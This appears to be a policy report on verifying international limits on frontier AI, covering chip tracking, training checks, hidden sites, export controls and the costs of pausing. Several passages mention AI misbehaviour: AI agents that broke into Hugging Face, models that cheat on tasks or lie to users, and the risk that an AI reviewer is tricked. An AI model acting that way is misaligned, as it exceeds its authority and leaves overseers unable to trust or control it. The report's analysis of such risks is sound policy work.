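| What follows a breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and possibly force | Chips refuse the work, and developers of the most dangerous systems are strictly liable for harm | Loss of chips, or of the licences that keep them running |

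Under the halt, companies could keep running existing models, and research on specialised AI for medicine or materials could continue. But anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model using more than 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that much training in about a week, so the rule would apply to many university projects. Inspectors would approve only training methods on an agreed list.

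A weakness of the draft is that the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection on its own soil. The two countries would form the Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

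A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If sanctions failed, the draft would treat pre-emptive action as self-defence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concedes that leaders may be unwilling to use force, but expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be frightened enough to enforce the deal. That is plausible against a small state, but much less so between the United States and China, where an attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war.

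Aguirre's design needs less diplomacy at the start, because one government can impose caps on its own companies and the few firms that make AI chips can build the caps into them. But chips already in use don't have these caps. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that Aguirre's includes a chip registry, off-switches and approval before training, but no method of finding hidden facilities.

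The nuclear model has the longest record. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think even one failure with superintelligence could be as deadly as a large nuclear war, so they consider that record inadequate. Belfield would also create a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. China would have to accept a lesser status, much like NPT members outside the five allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

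### Finding the chips and registering them

All three designs depend on knowing where the AI chips are. The research institute Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has located the buildings for only about 15% of them, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Investigators could trace most of the others through sales records, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

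New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. If a factory refused this monitoring, the draft treaty would require it to stop producing AI chips.

States would next register every cluster above a certain size. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each member would have 120 days to declare the location, type and number of chips in every larger cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and would update the list every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

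Inspectors can check a register by visiting the buildings and counting the chips. They could also check a chip's location from a distance by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers for this would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the timing method as new but not invasive, and visits as established but invasive.

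A location check shows only where a chip is. The same chip could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Training an AI model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, and it draws power in a distinctive pattern. Ansari reports that software using these signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises training as something else.

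Inspectors could also limit the cables between chips, so that the cluster can run a model but is too slow to train one. This works less well as developers learn to train with little communication between chips.

A stronger check is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a hash of each one. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun the declared code and data from the saved weights, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, inspectors would need to rerun about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This confirms that the declared job took place, but to rule out a second, secret job, inspectors must also account for all the chips' working time.

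Researchers have not yet made this method secure and efficient enough for a treaty. On-chip meters that count operations are also unfinished. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years for chips containing them to become common. On that estimate, a system relying on these meters would be ready between 2032 and 2034 if work began now.

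Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Until those methods are ready, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power meters inside data centres. If these left too much doubt, the owner could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This is reliable, but it stops all the useful work the chips were doing.

A meter can be useful even if its chip cannot resist every attack. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but it could not easily do so on thousands without leaving traces. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's standard, which requires only that inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. A flaw inserted at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip.

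Remote off-switches, which would stop a chip working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence, would make enforcement much faster but raise the strongest political objections. The IAEA has no such power over a country's reactors, and few governments would give Washington, or a body it dominated, the ability to shut down their AI. A switch that needed several governments' agreement would be more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

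### Hidden sites

A cheater would keep its most important chips off the register, but satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one test in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

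The table compares how visible a site is with how quickly it could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The times are scaled from the treaty drafters' estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap.

| H100s at the site | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
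| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | Two servers | 2 years |

A site small enough to escape satellites could therefore break the cap within weeks. A site with 10,000 chips could exceed it about five times over in the six days that the treaty might allow for an explanation and entry. Passing the cap would not in itself produce a superintelligence. Stricter caps are harder to verify because they can be broken sooner. At a looser limit of 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years to reach the cap.

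Electricity records can help find large sites, but crypto mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. They expect detecting hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. Their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection is based on a single study that used public sources, so intelligence agencies may do better.

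Insiders are probably the best source of information on small sites. A secret project needs engineers, suppliers and officials, any of whom might report it. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

| Step | Available now | Still needs development | How intrusive |
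|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Sales and customs records, company documents, satellite images | A worldwide chip registry | Low for most owners |
| Register clusters | Declarations and visits | Location checks by signal delay, tamper-resistant trackers | High for visits, low for delay checks |
| Check their use | Inspectors, cameras, power meters, switching chips off | Secure meters, proofs of training, remote off-switches | High now, and potentially lower with good meters |
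| Find hidden sites | Informants, intelligence, satellites for large sites | Reliable ways to find small sites | High for searches and for monitoring researchers |

### Can anyone verify a ban on recursive self-improvement?

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) is harder to verify than a cap on training. It would forbid a company from using software for one purpose while allowing it to use the same software for others, and no instrument can show whether a person or an AI system thought of an experiment. Arms inspectors, by contrast, have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

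Scher examines the related question of how to verify a ban on frontier AI research, whether done by people or AI systems, and lists 28 possible methods. Inside a known company, an AI reviewer could read all the code, experiment logs and prompts, and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. Auditors could also work at the company full-time, as government inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

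Inspectors could also read the code of every large training run and look for methods developed after the ban. A secret laboratory might still discover such methods, but it could not use them on the world's biggest clusters without revealing itself to inspectors.

This check suits a ban on all frontier research much better than a ban on RSI. Under a ban on all frontier research, a new training method is itself evidence of a violation. Under a ban on RSI, people may still do research, so a company can say that its staff invented the method, and inspectors must work out whether that is true. A waiting period is easier to verify because inspectors need to establish which model the company is using rather than who invented a method.

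Small hidden clusters are an even greater problem. Scher cites a study that found developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. That is below the 16-chip limit at which the draft treaty requires registration. However, a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which ideas also work at full size.

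As long as people do the research, a secret project also needs rare experts. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward, and intelligence services might notice if leading ones disappeared from public work. An AI system that can do the research removes this clue, because its owner can copy it and it needs only chips to run. However, monitoring an AI system's every action raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person's.

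A ban could greatly reduce research even if verification were imperfect. Most researchers and investors obey the law, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. This guess is speculative and has little bearing on a state that secretly orders the work. A government could probably enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement reasonably well against companies it can inspect. Two rival states could be highly confident of each other's compliance only if they already monitored almost every relevant AI chip. With that monitoring in place, a cap on training would be much easier to verify.

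### Does the chance to limit AI shrink over time?

Barnett argues that by the time governments decide to restrain AI, they could have lost the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it. The table lists five of them.

| Development | Why it makes restraint harder | Could governments reverse it? |
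|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to more owners and countries | Inspectors must find more sites | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Smaller clusters become dangerous | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Inspectors must control every place that could run it | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Limits cost more and lose public support | With difficulty |
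| AI companies gain political influence | They can block new laws | Yes |

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, 100 would be enough in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or just over a year at the 60-fold rate. Inspectors would then have to find hardware that fits in a shipping container, instead of large buildings with cooling towers.

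Verification would suddenly become harder once a dangerous model existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Its owner cannot prove that every copy is gone, because training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training, including on small clusters.

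Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor. Models may soon be able to do this. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. A year later, Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its research and development. An agreement reached now would probably have to require monitoring of what AI systems are asked to do, which the drafters had hoped to avoid.

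Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Barnett acknowledges this and concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise such a point only after passing it. But the same uncertainty means that governments could have more time than Barnett fears. Chip manufacturing is among the most complex industrial processes, and new methods have taken decades to mature, so production may remain concentrated for years.

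Some means of restraint will also improve. Secure meters and location checks could make an agreement in the 2030s less intrusive than one that put foreign inspectors in data centres today. Serious incidents could increase political support. But even at the slower of the two rates of algorithmic progress, the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous would fall by a factor of more than 400 in the five and a half years that meters would take to become widespread, according to Ansari's fastest estimate.

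This favours inexpensive steps that would keep a halt possible. Barnett recommends that governments trace existing chips, require location checks on new ones, fund research on monitoring, and encourage small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them. These measures would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt, and they would not slow AI development much in the meantime.

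### What governments agreed in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one to AI. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither quoted text mentions inspections or a limit on development.

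The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, if they knew. OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so the channel will work only if companies detect and report incidents promptly.

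Days later, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could help American officials understand what an agreement would have to cover, but the accord does not bind any Chinese company. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported at the same time that Trump had dismissed appeals for closer cooperation with Beijing.

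Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how the promise would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

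Even a written promise about military decisions would not restrict the development of more capable models. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

Britain has proposed a compact among the G20, the group of major economies. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and so most of the governments with power over the chip supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, is not a member. Taiwan is also outside the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept AI inspections under a similar arrangement.

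So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk. The staged plan by Scher and colleagues starts in roughly the same place, with building confidence and sharing information. Barnett suggests that the two countries next tell each other where their major data centres are. Most of these are already visible by satellite, so the disclosure would reveal little, and each country could check whether the other's declarations were honest.

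### Why would each power join or cheat?

The United States has more to lose from a halt, because it is ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American technological lead. It would also stop American companies from using their much larger supply of compute to extend that lead. To accept a halt, an American government would have to believe that being first offers little protection if nobody can control the result.

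China has a stronger strategic reason to accept a halt, because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. Joining the agreement would also give Chinese companies access to chips that Washington now denies them. But an agreement that froze the present distribution of chips and models would preserve China's disadvantage. Chinese leaders might prefer to keep catching up, especially if they doubt that superintelligence is near or dangerous.

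Both governments would worry that foreign inspectors in a data centre could learn commercial secrets, and military sites may hold large numbers of AI chips that neither side wants to show. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also makes those sites an obvious place to hide violations. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Those inspections counted missiles, though, which are harder to copy than software.

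Informants would probably be less useful in China than in the United States, where journalists, courts and former employees reveal a great deal about AI companies. China could therefore learn more from open sources about American compliance than the United States could about Chinese compliance. American negotiators would have reason to demand more inspections to make up for this, which Chinese negotiators could reasonably see as unequal.

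States would be most tempted to cheat if a small secret project could lead to superintelligence within months, and fear that the other side was already running one would add to the temptation. Uncertainty about recursive self-improvement therefore affects both how much time an agreement would gain and whether it can last.

Smaller states have less influence over AI but could become havens for companies that want to avoid the rules. Under the draft treaty, only members can buy AI chips, which gives smaller states a reason to join.

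### Do export controls help or hinder?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its allies restrict exports of the machines that make them. Belfield, whom Ansari cites, describes these rules as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips. Most assessments that Belfield reviewed found that relatively few chips had been diverted, although some reached China through other countries.

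Export controls can support an agreement by keeping chip production in a few places, where inspectors could track every new chip, and by giving the United States something to offer. They also create an immediate market for verification technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends developing location checks now to catch smugglers and using the experience for wider agreements later.

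Export controls can also undermine an agreement. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records, so inspectors would later struggle to find them. Tight controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue. Some experts consider China generations behind in chipmaking, while others think its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs.

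The effect of controls depends partly on what they cover. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones for many years. A country that joined an agreement, built up its factories and then withdrew would therefore be far more dangerous than one that had only bought chips. For this reason, the draft treaty would normally approve chip sales between members, but require the United States and China to agree on every transfer of chipmaking equipment.

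American policy does not yet offer China that bargain. Udinmwen reports that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies while the leaders met in Shenzhen. If Beijing expects the restrictions to continue whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept limits and a strong reason to become self-sufficient. Washington could offer to relax its controls on chips in return for registration and monitoring, while keeping those on equipment, which do most to preserve a supply chain that inspectors can follow. The risk is that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. The offer would also lose value as China's own chips improved.

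## What do limits cost, and what do critics propose instead?

Even if every developer and state obeyed them, limits would delay any benefits from AI, and they could lead to a sudden jump in capability or leave too much power in a few hands. Some critics would rather prepare society for powerful AI than slow it down, while others think the proposed limits are far too weak.

### What a year's delay costs in lives

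Dario Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI would mean more people die of diseases it could have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is also dangerous.

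Worldwide, 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.08 points.

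| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the delay | Lives lost if AI would prevent all deaths | Lives lost if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 164 million | 62 million | 6 million |
| 0.5 points | 41 million | 62 million | 6 million |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 62 million | 6 million |

The weakest part of this calculation is the first column, because nobody has measured how much a year of delay improves safety. The calculation also assumes that cures arrive with the AI, although new drugs need years of clinical trials. But if a year's delay in AI still makes every cure a year later, the same number of people die waiting, only further in the future. Delay causes few extra deaths where trials rather than a lack of ideas hold medicine back, or where a limit exempts medical AI, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

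Bostrom's calculation also deliberately leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent them from being born, so counting them makes even a small reduction in risk worth a long delay. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse leaving them out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs AI-driven growth against extinction. The planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a nearly negligible risk, particularly if growth is fast and the planner cares about the distant future.

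Bostrom compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400, building it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

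Most proposals would delay superintelligence rather than ban it permanently, so Bostrom's model of how long to wait is more relevant. In this model, safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to a certain level.

That level depends heavily on how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which implies that people have an average of 40 years left to live. The actual death rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are far from old age. The table shows the model's solutions for both rates.

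| Yearly fall in risk | Stop waiting at this risk, if 2.5% die each year | Stop waiting at this risk, if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The lower death rate is more realistic for a wait of a few years, but over several decades today's population would age and its death rate would rise. With either rate, a higher risk is acceptable in the model when safety research is slow, because waiting achieves little.

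Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent. But Bostrom would move quickly only until a superintelligent system was nearly ready, and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from the real system. He also notes that old and ill people lose most by waiting, so no single date suits everyone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people would accept more, which is a reason not to leave the choice to developers.

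### How a pause can lead to a jump

A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. If more chips and better algorithms together raise effective compute 12-fold each year, a developer's first training run after a two-year pause could use 144 times as much effective compute as its last run before the pause.

| Years since the pause began | No pause | Sudden release after two years | Release at double the usual pace | Release at the usual pace |
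|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 144 | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,728 | 144 | 12 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 20,736 | 20,736 | 144 |

If a limit is lifted suddenly, developers jump to where they would have been without it, skipping the intermediate models from which researchers and the public could have learned. If it is loosened gradually, so that developers progress at double the usual pace, they catch up in two years and build those models along the way. At the usual pace, the two-year delay is permanent. Gradual loosening avoids the jump only if an authority can still enforce the limit during that period. Short pauses are much less of a problem, since 60 days at this rate would add only a factor of 1.5.

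The example assumes that chips and ideas accumulate at full speed. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train frontier models, and researchers must test some ideas in large training runs. *Cruxes for overhang*, another LessWrong post, compares two simple possibilities: developers catch up with the curve they would have followed, or they resume at the old rate. It says the truth is probably somewhere in between, but exactly where is uncertain.

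The overhang argument has little historical support. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* answers "No", apart from partial exceptions such as land speed records. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 may be a better example. AI also differs from most technologies because its chips still earn money from customers during a pause, which gives companies a reason to keep buying them.

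Developers could also use the extra chips for safety. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, and on the developer keeping to this plan instead of using all its chips to catch up.

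### Limits and the concentration of power

A limit that slows every company equally tends to preserve their ranking. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive called for pacing development.

The leader's advantage can also compound. In a November 2026 presentation to investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less compute. A fourfold multiplier would cut 100 units of compute to 25, and a second would cut that to about 6. Anthropic expects Claude will be able to find such multipliers by itself.

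In June, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that made it less useful for developing rival frontier models. Users would not have known when the safeguards were active. The company wrote that it did not want to accelerate the developers most willing to break its rules, and estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers, according to Willison.

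The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite arrangement in a thread that Willison quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argues that the frontier then does not advance "by definition", and that no company gains a dangerous amount of power. He would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it, but he argues that a leading company that calls for a slowdown should start with its own best model.

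Howard's rule would stop the leader from using its best model to extend its lead. It would also make being first less valuable, which would give developers less reason to cut precautions. But the frontier could still advance. Suppose company A's model scores 100 and company B's scores 96. B uses A's model in its research until its own reaches 101. The restriction then moves to B, and A can use B's model to overtake it again. The leader could also continue its research with human researchers and older models, or keep its best model secret so that it is never ranked. And the developers allowed to use the leader's model would include some that take fewer precautions.

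*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that a company using a model internally, even a secret one, should have to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. Such access is valuable, as shown in August 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used it for coding before the launch of GPT-5. The rule would reduce the advantage of secrecy, but it could also speed up the field by giving every company the best research tool.

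Government limits could also give states too much power. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a possible limit on yearly growth in AI capability, but warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

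That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, since a company or state that controlled it alone could have more power than any inspectorate. It is much weaker if superintelligence is distant, because the surveillance would still begin now. Bostrom considers it safest for a leading developer to slow down within its own lead, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, but the leader is only a few months ahead.

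### Reforming institutions instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this sets the pace of AI's effects. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

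Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, using AI to make discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4. Halving the testing time instead would cut it to 8. They therefore ask how regulators could speed up testing, for instance by using computer simulations.

Their argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that it spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

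Kapoor and colleagues favour a range of defences against AI, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected. Faster repair of software flaws is one example. Such defences work against any developer's model, including one built in a country that ignores limits.

If organisations' slow adoption of AI delays its effects, limits on development would achieve less than their supporters hope. But this premise is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A hospital must choose to adopt AI before it can benefit, but AI can harm organisations that haven't adopted it, as when agents broke into Hugging Face. AI developers can also use a new model for research as soon as it is ready. If a catastrophe could begin in either of these ways, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection, and the case for limits would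 be stronger.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that frontier agents had written. They published those results in July, before OpenAI released Astra, and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that progress will be closer to linear than explosive, because adding agents and compute also adds waste and repetition. If AI soon became good at open-ended research, its capabilities could advance faster than institutions could reform.

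They also assume that highly capable models will remain widely available. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the same of hacking ability. If it is right, society needs resilience whatever the law requires of the leading companies. If a few companies could keep the strongest models to themselves, limits on those companies would be much more effective.

The main difficulty with their alternative, building resilience, is that slow institutions are also slow to reform. A hospital that needs five years to adopt a useful AI tool may need as long to replace its vulnerable computers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and that time could be used to build resilience.

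### Is anything short of a halt enough?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think pacing is much too weak. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will keep improving past the human level, that superintelligence will probably pursue goals, and that current methods will probably give it the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with these methods.

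Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. They also point out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as preventing models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. These failures show that current alignment methods are unreliable, but not that better ones would take decades to develop.

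Amodei expects an extra year or two to be very useful. He compares a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says today's models offer an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution are enough.

In Gan's model, whether one country could slow down alone depends on how difficult alignment is. Safety research must halve the danger almost six times to keep the risk below about 1.6% per company per month. If all compute went to safety, this would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. That is within the 30 months the model allows before a rival could overtake, so a slowdown by one country could be possible. If safety research were half as productive, the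 work would take at least 34 months, and at a tenth of the productivity it would take more than 14 years. In both of these cases, a slowdown would require an agreement that also bound the country's rivals.

The speed of progress also matters. If capability rises gradually, developers can correct mistakes in one model before they build a much stronger one. If AI-led research produces superintelligence within months, there may be no time for this, and a pause that waits for clear warning signs could come too late. Lifland wants to pause immediately and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

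An early halt would prevent researchers from studying the stronger systems they most need to understand. Bostrom would pause later for this reason. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A late pause is better only if developers can build and study such a system without losing control of it.
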